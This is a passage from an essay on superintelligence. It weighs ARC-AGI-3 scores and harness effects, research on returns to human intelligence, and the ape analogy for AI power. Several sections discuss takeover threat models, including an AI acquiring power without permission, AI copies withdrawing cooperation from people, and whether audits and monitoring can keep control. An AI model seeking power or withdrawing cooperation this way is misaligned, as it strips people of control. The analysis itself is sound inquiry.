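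ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, played the maze game tu93 in a special setup that let it run code. Astra wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the game's patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened in the game. Astra learned while it was being used, since nobody retrained it between levels.

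The table gives scores from ARC Prize, including those in ARC Prize's *Results*, its public leaderboard.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
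| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no model scored much above 0.5% on it. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%, although the leaderboard appears to combine results from different test conditions.

Those conditions explain Astra's two scores, which came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

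OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest disappeared as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's response that standard settings keep comparisons fair, but ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

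Both settings let the model retain its own reasoning, as people do by default, without giving it any information about a particular game. So 99.9% seems the better estimate of how well Astra can learn these games, while 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models.

ARC Prize gives humans a score of 100% because people can solve every game, but a typical person would score lower. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore closer to an ordinary person in July than its official score suggested.

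Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With OpenAI's harness, Astra instead used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize revised some of its figures after publication, according to TNW, so the percentages may be a little off.

That result meets only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The number of actions measures experience within the game, but not what Astra already knew from training, which could have included many other games.

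### Practice for the test

Companies can train their models for a test without seeing the hidden questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained that version on the test's public practice puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that a Gemini model, given grids of numbers, correctly used ARC's colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for. The model had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

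Systems with no earlier training do much worse. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in its 2025 competition, trains a tiny network only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 to 34% of puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set, but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Higher scores therefore seem to come mostly from some kind of preparation, though these results don't show how much of it has to involve ARC puzzles.

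Some models seem to have become good at the type of puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 without gaining much ability to explore a new environment. If their high scores had come purely from becoming better learners, more of them would probably do well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Grok 4.7, from xAI, scored only 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but 10.1% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the difference may come from the harness, which can hide a model's ability to learn over a long game.

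The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of models, provides similar evidence. In November 2026 it adopted a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, while expensive American models did well. Familiarity with public tests could explain part of the fall, but the new tasks may also just be harder for smaller models.

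Practice on similar games could help a lot with ARC-AGI-3, even though the scored games are secret. Suppose designers build games from common parts such as keys, doors and guards, and each game uses four parts. If a model has practised with 90% of the parts, it will know all four in about 66% of new games (0.9^4). Those games would still be new as a whole, but the model would have to learn only how the parts fit together. We can't tell from the scores how much models benefited from this kind of practice.

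This would make the scores weaker evidence of learning from scratch, but it wouldn't make the ability useless. Most real problems also combine familiar parts. An engineer who designs a new bridge already knows about steel, loads and wind. Targeted training is a serious objection only if the skill doesn't carry over beyond games of this type.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Unlike most workplaces, the games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

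A test with a simulated robot shows that AI systems still have limited ability to apply what they learn to new settings. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis asked nine language models to write code that controlled a humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested in rooms with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

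GPT-6 Astra, which had learned nearly all the hidden ARC games, scored just 46 points with the robot. Skill at discovering the rules of a game evidently doesn't carry over fully to grasping objects, even in a simulation. The control software may partly explain the low score, and five runs is little practice. The newer model's 71 points suggest that the weakness is shrinking, though OpenAI may have trained it on robot tasks in the meantime.

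### Generality and power

The evidence is strongest for a general method. The same few techniques have worked for board games, text, images and proteins, wherever developers could supply enough data or a reliable way to score attempts. Broad training also works, since one model can now write programs, answer medical questions and solve olympiad problems. Evidence that systems can learn quickly while in use is newer, and it is good for small, closed worlds but still thin for open-ended ones. Premise 5 is therefore too strong as a general claim about AI systems, though it describes some of them well.

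Broad training may be enough to make an AI quite powerful. Law, finance and programming rely heavily on knowledge that is already written down, and an AI trained on all three could combine them, for example by finding a legal way to move money and writing the software to do it.

A general method gives power mainly to whoever controls the training. If developers have to collect the data, pay for the computers and check the results, they also decide which fields an AI enters. An AI that could run this process itself could add one field after another without anyone's permission, even if it learned slowly.

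An AI's ability to learn while in use matters most against opponents, because they change their tactics. If a rival adopts new tactics every 30 days and developers need 60 days to retrain an AI, it will always be prepared for tactics the rival has already abandoned. An AI that can adapt to each change in two days is prepared for the remaining 28 days. It also needs less help from its developers, who might not know that the situation has changed.

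However, what a model learns while it is being used can be short-lived. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so its new knowledge was in its notes, hidden reasoning and programs, and anything that wasn't saved would be gone by the next session. Saved notes and programs work best when a few rules can describe the environment, as in a maze with guards. They may be a poor substitute for further training when expertise consists of knowing tens of thousands of patterns, as it seems to in human chess.

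## How much do clever people gain from being clever?

The eighth premise of the case against superintelligence is that more intelligence does not bring proportionally more power. Chollet argued for this in 2017 by pointing to people with exceptional IQs. If problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, he wrote, these people would lead lives far outside the normal range, solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that exceptional intelligence alone doesn't give people exceptional control over their circumstances.

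IQ scores only rank people, so they can't show whether power grows in proportion to intelligence. But researchers can test whether people with higher scores get more education, money and influence, and whether those gains stop above a certain score.

### Average gains

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) reprints Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies that tested people and later recorded their education, occupation and income. The table gives the average correlations of intelligence tests and two other predictors with these outcomes, corrected for measurement error.

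| Predictor | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Parents' social position | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

On these figures, someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115) earns, on average, 0.2 standard deviations more than the mean income. Test scores account for only 4% of the variance in income (0.20 squared), compared with 31% of the variance in education.

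The income figure is low partly because some studies measured income too early. At ages 20 to 24 the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.01, presumably because many of the cleverest people were still studying or had just started work. By the late thirties it was 0.31. When Strenze kept only samples of people who were tested before age 19 and followed past 29, the average correlation was 0.23.

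These correlations don't prove that intelligence causes success. Children of educated, well-off parents tend to do better both on tests and in their careers. Schools and employers also use tests to select people, so a high score can help someone get a place or a job whatever the test measures. But in most studies, test scores and family background (the parents' education, occupation and income) each predict success even after researchers control for the other, so both probably matter.

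Strenze also lists results from other meta-analyses. Intelligence correlates at 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, which is much higher than its correlation with income. This suggests that people gain more in capability than in pay, though the studies used different samples and corrections. The correlation is 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group and only 0.07 with success in negotiations. The negotiation figure would matter a great deal for a claim about power, but it comes from just five studies with 862 people.

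### The highest earners

Chollet's argument is about exceptional people, and an average over everyone could hide what happens to them. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examines the top of the wage scale in Sweden, where military service was compulsory and the armed forces tested nearly all young men. It compares men's test scores at age 18 or 19 with their wages at ages 35 to 45. Fortune (2023) puts the sample at 59,387 men.

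Over most of the wage scale, better-paid men scored clearly higher on cognitive tests. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice as much as the next 2%. Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only cognitive skills, only men and only one country.

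The test also can't identify exceptional people. It gives each man a score from 1 to 9. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age*, which used scores from 1969–70, equates a 9 with an IQ above about 126. Roughly one man in 25 scores that high. A competent engineer and a once-in-a-century mathematician could both get a 9, so the data can't show how people with IQs of 150 or more fare.

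An average of +1 may seem low for the best-paid men in a country, but we should expect something like it even if ability never stops paying. Suppose that ability and income both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4, with no plateau anywhere. The top 1% of earners have incomes that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 0.4 gives their average ability:

0.4 × 2.67 = +1.07

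With Strenze's correlation of 0.23, it would be only +0.61. Income depends on many other things, so most people with the highest incomes had several of those things go well, and few of them are also among the cleverest.

The low average ability of top earners is therefore not evidence that extra ability stops raising earnings. It is harder to explain why their average ability levels off, because in this model it would rise from about +0.5 at the 90th percentile of earners to +1.07 in the top 1%.

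### Two different questions

Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever high earners are. Chollet's argument depends on how much people gain from being clever, and the two questions can have very different answers.

Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 are exceptionally able. Two of them (20%) get top jobs, and so do 20 of the other 990 (about 2%). An exceptionally able person is therefore about ten times as likely as anyone else to get a top job. But only 2 of the 22 people in top jobs are exceptionally able, so someone who met all 22 might conclude that ability hardly matters.

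Returns to ability can be steady even if average ability dips slightly among the very top earners. In the model with a correlation of 0.4, earners between the 97th and 99th percentiles have an average ability of +0.83, against +1.07 for the top 1%. If a quarter of the top 1% instead got their jobs through their families and were of average ability, the average for the top 1% would fall to +0.80, slightly below the group beneath it, even though the return to ability would be unchanged for everyone else.

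Finland's army also tests conscripts, and Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, asked both questions about Finnish men. He too used earnings at ages 35 to 45. The Finnish results look much like the Swedish ones for the lower 90% of earners, but they show no plateau above that. The table compares his figures with the simple model's predictions.

| Position among earners | Average ability percentile in Finland | Model with a correlation of 0.4 |
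|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 64 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 78 |

Terviö emphasises that ability rises more steeply near the top. This is also true in the model, because the top few percentiles of a bell curve are much further apart than those in the middle. His results are therefore good evidence against a plateau in Finland, but weak evidence that extra ability pays more at higher levels.

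When he grouped men by ability instead of income, earnings rose with scores at every level, again slightly more steeply at the top. Scores still overlapped a great deal between income levels. A man at the 10th percentile of earners who scored better than three quarters of the men at his income level would score slightly above the middle of the men at the 80th percentile.

Nobody has explained why the two countries differ. Terviö wonders whether rich Swedes take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records leave out, or whether some future high earners in Sweden did not try hard on the test. His note is a preliminary draft. Until someone explains the difference, the plateau in Swedish records can't support a general law.

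### Chief executives and politicians

Running a large company brings power over many people as well as a high income. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish records on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. For each man they had three measurements from age 18: cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

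Large companies were those with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive of such a company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, the top 5% for the three traits combined, and the top 0.1% for income. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other men in corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive but did not run a large company in those seven years. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that these chief executives received.

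The psychologist's rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. Family connections helped too, since chief executives who had inherited a role in a family firm tended to score lower. But on average, chief executives' pay and the size of their companies rose almost linearly with cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues suggest that such traits are necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They have good evidence that the traits aren't sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability, because half of the chief executives of large companies scored below the top 17%.

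Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people would not want the job because the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. This is a guess, but it shows a problem with using careers to measure what intelligence can achieve. A mathematician who turns down the chance to run a company to work on number theory counts in the data as someone whose intelligence brought little power. An AI that wanted power, or needed it for some other goal, would not have this preference.

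*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covered all of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators, and found that they were on average cleverer than the population and had higher leadership scores. This was still true when comparing people from the same family background, and politicians came fairly evenly from all social classes. Some economic models predict instead that less competent people are more likely to enter politics, because they give up less by leaving their old jobs, so politics could plausibly reward ability less than business does. Sweden may be unusually good at choosing politicians, and an average advantage in getting elected doesn't show that the cleverest politicians gain the most influence.

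### Can a person be too clever?

A leader may lose influence if followers can't understand him. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that the best IQ for a leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. That would be 118 in a group with an average of 100, and 133 in a group with an average of 115. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested the theory on 379 middle managers. Colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

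The study measured how other people saw leaders, which may differ from what the leaders achieved. In Strenze's list, intelligence correlates at 0.33 with the productivity of the group a person leads, but at only 0.17 with ratings by peers. The limit also varies from group to group, so it has more to do with communication than with intelligence. A leader who is hard to understand can hire someone to explain his decisions, and an AI might adjust its explanations to each listener.

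Chollet also suggested that very clever people are more prone to certain mental illnesses, which may be a sign that brains become harder to coordinate as their parts improve. In Strenze's list, people with higher scores have schizophrenia less often but anorexia more often, though the anorexia figure comes from only 484 people. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that any biological system tends to break down outside the conditions it evolved for. If he is right, the illnesses reflect how human brains developed rather than a general limit on intelligence.

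The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, followed people much further up the scale. It gave bright children of about 12 or 13 a college admissions test, which was hard enough to reveal differences in ability among them. Decades later, the highest scorers within the top 1% had earned more doctorates and patents than those who had barely reached it. The top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, so ability kept making a difference well beyond the point where the Swedish test stops. However, early praise and special courses may have helped the highest scorers, and doctorates and patents measure achievement rather than power.

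Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked for a point at which more ability becomes harmful and found none in data on more than 48,000 people from four large American and British studies. For most outcomes, including income, the relationship with ability was close to a straight line. Samples of the general population contain very few people with extreme scores, so this is better evidence about the range up to an IQ of perhaps 130 or 140 than about genius.

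Chollet is right that exceptionally intelligent people rarely gain exceptional power. But if he means that extra intelligence stops being useful to people, he is wrong. Within the human range it keeps helping, though much less than all the other influences on a career combined.

### Von Neumann

Chollet claims that people with exceptional IQs don't solve major problems. Yudkowsky quotes Scott Aaronson's response, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, was a founder of game theory, helped to design the first atomic bombs, influenced the design of nearly every later computer, and advised the American government on nuclear weapons.

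His life supports both sides. His work changed the balance of power between countries, but the power belonged mostly to governments. Building the bomb took factories, uranium and tens of thousands of workers, which his intelligence could not supply. He favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the American government never fought one.

Yudkowsky argues that we can learn little about a superhuman AI even from von Neumann, because all human brains have the same parts, in slightly different sizes and conditions. Von Neumann's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times as fast. It probably contained no complex new machinery either, because such machinery needs many genes working together. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. The chance that a person has all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.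 Natural selection can hardly favour a gene that is useful only in such a rare combination, so complicated adaptations become either universal or extinct.

This argument is sound for complex machinery, but it doesn't prove that a larger or faster brain would bring much more power. Yudkowsky's evidence for that claim comes from games. No person, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the best players, but AlphaGo Zero did. So the best human performance isn't a limit on all minds in every activity, though it may still be one in activities such as politics, where a program can't practise millions of times against itself.

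Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. He infers that human minds combine poorly because they can communicate only through slow speech and writing, so one slightly better mind can beat thousands. But this was a single game, and chess doesn't require players to manage supplies or win allies. If minds in general are hard to combine, that would also limit what many copies of an AI could achieve together, unless they could share their thoughts more directly.

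### From people to machines

The studies of income and leadership compare individuals, each with one body and one working life. A company can't make a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer or have her do ten years of work in one, but with enough computers it could do both with an AI. A thousand copies of a program that thinks ten times as fast as she does would do 10,000 engineer-years of thinking in a year, even if each copy were no cleverer than she is. The returns to IQ don't measure this advantage. Some of it would be lost while the copies waited for experiments, deliveries and people's decisions.

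The number of top positions is also limited. If everyone became cleverer overnight, a country would still have one prime minister and a company one chief executive. Studies of people's careers therefore partly measure who gets these positions, and can't show how much more a whole population of cleverer minds would discover or build.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that we can't learn from von Neumann's life whether a mind far beyond his would be enormously powerful. He can easily imagine a world in which such a mind would have that power and von Neumann would still be no more impressive than he was. This seems mostly right, though it probably gives Chollet slightly too little credit. Suppose the chance that the cleverest people gain only modest power is 80% if returns to intelligence level off above the human range, and 60% if they don't. Someone undecided who sees that the cleverest people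 have gained only modest power should then move from 50% to about 57% in favour of levelling off.

The same reasoning also limits what Yudkowsky can claim. If differences in intelligence between people are too small to show a ceiling on the returns to intelligence, they are also too small to show that the returns continue. The table gives three invented relationships between ability and income, both measured in standard deviations above the mean.

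| Ability | Returns shrink | Returns stay constant | Returns grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At an ability of 3, adjacent columns differ by 0.09. In a sample the size of the Swedish one, only about 80 men would have an ability of 3 or more, and chance alone would typically shift their average income by about 0.11. Even with a test that measured that high, we could hardly tell the three relationships apart from the data. They differ greatly at an ability of 10, but no human has ever reached that level.

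Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a machine's IQ score may not predict its other abilities, so it isn't clear that "10 standard deviations above the mean" would describe a machine. An AI could score higher than von Neumann and still be a poor negotiator. To estimate how much power it could gain, we would have to measure how well it does the things that bring power, including persuading people, running organisations and making money against competitors.

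## Did intelligence give humans their power over other species?

Premise 8 covers differences between species as well as between individual humans, and people who worry about AI think the evidence about species favours them. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends more on human actions than on their own. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a short description of Bostrom's book, humans hold this position because their brains are cleverer, and a machine that surpassed those brains could put humans in the gorillas' position. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem.

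### The argument from apes

The argument has four premises:

1. People have a great deal of power over other apes, which have almost none over people.
2. People have this power because their brains can do things that ape brains can't.
3. The difference between the two kinds of brain is modest.
4. An AI could differ from people by at least as much.

Conclusion: an AI could have as much power over people as people have over apes.

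Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that if we build machines with superhuman intelligence, we will have to find a way to keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves.

Bostrom defended the third premise in a TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 word symbols. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Bostrom concluded that a slightly larger brain with a few changes in its wiring accounts for the whole difference between using broken-off branches and building ballistic missiles.

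He based the fourth premise on physics. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These differences suggest that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, but they only concern hardware, and a computer's intelligence also depends on the program it runs.

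Yudkowsky uses apes mainly to test other people's arguments. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he asks why an argument against superhuman AI wouldn't also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet says that a mind's environment limits what it can do, but chimpanzees are limited by their environment too. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have seen that even the cleverest never built a rocket, and wrongly concluded that no primate would ever walk on the Moon.

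In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell makes a similar reply to Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either. Yet people still have power over chimpanzees. If Russell is right about chimpanzees' memory, people gained that power without being better at every mental ability, which is also evidence against premise 9 of the case against superintelligence.

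### Explorers who died where others lived

The main objection is to the second premise of the argument from apes. On this view, people's power comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations and that no one person could invent. A person with a modern brain but no inherited knowledge would therefore be little threat to a gorilla.

Bostrom's own figures give this objection some support. If the Earth were one year old, he said, our species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds. People have had much the same brains for about 300 times as long as they have had industry. But even before industry, hunters with stone-tipped weapons probably helped wipe out many large animals.

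In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two well-supplied ships. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, although Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. They knew how to hunt seals through holes in the ice, build snow houses and sew warm clothes from caribou skin.

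Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people showed them nardoo, a fern that can be made into flour, but the explorers didn't copy every step of the preparation. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and missing those steps probably left too much of the enzyme in their food. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

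The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the people around them, but they couldn't work out in a year or two what others had learned over centuries. The Franklin case is unclear, though, because the land might not have fed more than 100 extra people however much they knew. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island with a crew of six. He learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, then completed the Northwest Passage. So a capable outsider could learn much of this quickly if he had teachers and was willing to learn from them.

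### Better wheels without better understanding

Henrich's cases don't show how people first developed such methods. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex 2019) describes an experiment on this question. Players adjusted a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the hub let the wheel gain speed more easily, while an unbalanced arrangement could give it a better start.

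French students played in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous player's last two designs and their results. Afterwards, they took a ten-question test, predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

| | First players | Fifth players |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt, metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
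| Score on the test of understanding, out of 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the people in the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement without understanding the wheel any better.

In another 14 chains, players could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 players who inherited a theory got one that covered both the balance of the wheel and the spread of its weights. Those whose theory covered just one of these mostly experimented with that one, and understood the other less well than players with no theory.

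This is good evidence that a design can improve faster than anyone's understanding of it. It is weaker evidence about what culture adds. No student made all 25 attempts alone, so we can't tell whether one would have done as well as five in a row. The students also used their intelligence. They tended to try the more promising arrangements, and Derex accepts that this sped up the improvement. Robert Boyd, another of the researchers, said in a statement from Arizona State University (2019) that intelligence matters for human adaptation but isn't enough without the ability to learn from one another.

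### Toddlers and apes

If culture explains human power, people might differ from apes mostly in how well they learn from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea against the view that people simply have more general intelligence. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved, comparing quantities and reaching food with a stick. In the social tasks, subjects had to follow someone's gaze, use a hint about where a reward was hidden, or copy a solution an adult had demonstrated.

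| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | about 35% | about 35% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. More general intelligence should have helped them on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for learning from other people, which then help them learn everything else.

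The result does not show that people and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Herrmann and colleagues chose that age to test children before schooling affected them, but children might later overtake chimpanzees partly because their brains grow. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, who dealt with an adult of their own species and had been using language for about a year.

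The tasks may also be too crude to detect important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these animals are about as intelligent as apes, or similar scores on this test are weak evidence of similar intelligence. Chimpanzees' social skills may also be better than they looked in 2007. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees anticipated that someone with a false belief would look in the wrong place.

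### Culture needs a brain that can use it

Inherited knowledge explains a good deal of humans' power over other species, but brains matter too, because apes that grow up among people don't catch up with them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She did better than the boy at some physical tasks but never learned to talk. Apes' throats and mouths are poorly suited to speech, so Kanzi's keyboard of symbols was a fairer test. He learned about 200 symbols, whereas a six-year-old child knows thousands of words. The apes in the study by Herrmann and colleagues had also grown up in close contact with human carers.

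Learning from others and solving problems alone may not be separate abilities either. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems when both species lived in similar zoo conditions. Forss and colleagues suggest that natural selection for learning from others also improves individual learning. The study compared only two species, so some other difference between them could explain the result. But the result fits a hypothesis discussed in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, that brains and culture drove each other's growth while the human brain roughly tripled in size.

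A simple model shows how a modest change in brains could have an enormous effect through culture. Suppose each generation passes on a fixed share of what it knows and then makes some new inventions. Knowledge grows until as much is lost in each generation as is invented. The table shows how many inventions a species ends up with.

| Share passed on | One invention per generation | Two inventions per generation |
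|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 200 |

Doubling the rate of invention only doubles the stock of knowledge, while raising the share passed on to the next generation from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. So Bostrom could be right that the difference in brains was small, even if his critics are right that most of the resulting power came through culture.

If something like this happened, an AI couldn't gain its advantage in quite the same way. People with writing and computers already lose very little important knowledge, so their stock of it grows about as fast as they invent things. To get ahead, an AI would have to invent faster or make better use of what people already know.

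### Thinking with tools and other people

Chollet wrote that most human problem-solving happens outside individual brains. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins documented an example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation on an American navy ship. Some sailors sighted landmarks and read out their bearings, another wrote the numbers down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No one did the whole calculation, and with the chart, a sailor could use a ruler to solve a problem that would otherwise have taken trigonometry.

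In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. Since Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it without checking, they argued that it is part of his mind, just as Inga's memory is part of hers. Critics reply that a mind can use something without that thing becoming part of it. We don't have to settle this to answer a question about power, because Otto and Inga can both get to the museum. A fair contest between people and an AI would let both sides use their tools.

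Yudkowsky accepts that people rely on external tools but doubts that this would slow an AI down. People exchange information with their tools by reading, typing and talking, while an AI could have its tools built in and use them at high speed. That would help most with calculations and searches, and least with slow experiments.

### Power instead of intelligence

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that we should discuss power instead of intelligence. Modern people can change the planet's climate, but their distant ancestors could not. Since human biology has hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and technology. They say that modern people are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, and that AI is one more technology that increases human power. They see no useful sense in which an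 AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI capabilities to stop growing. They describe a sequence in which greater capabilities give AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and are trying to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that step, so that even very capable systems don't acquire dangerous power.

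Their historical comparison is sound, but it doesn't show what better brains would do, because the brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky makes the opposite mistake when he uses the year 1517 to illustrate a gap in cognitive ability. He says that someone from 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people today, so the example is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than for his.

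The claim that people gain from AI too is an important correction to the gorilla problem, but it holds only while the AI does what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person who teams up with a machine can hardly do better than play its moves. Suppose that on some task that matters for power, a person alone scores 10, an AI alone scores 100 and the two together score 105. While the AI cooperates, the person is more powerful than the AI would be alone. If it stops, she drops to 10 unless she has another AI of similar ability that still cooperates. If the other AI is a copy with the same fault, it may stop cooperating too.

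Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls such as audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. If these work, people can keep the score of 105. But we can't conclude that the controls will work just because people are more capable with AI than without it.

### What people have that apes didn't

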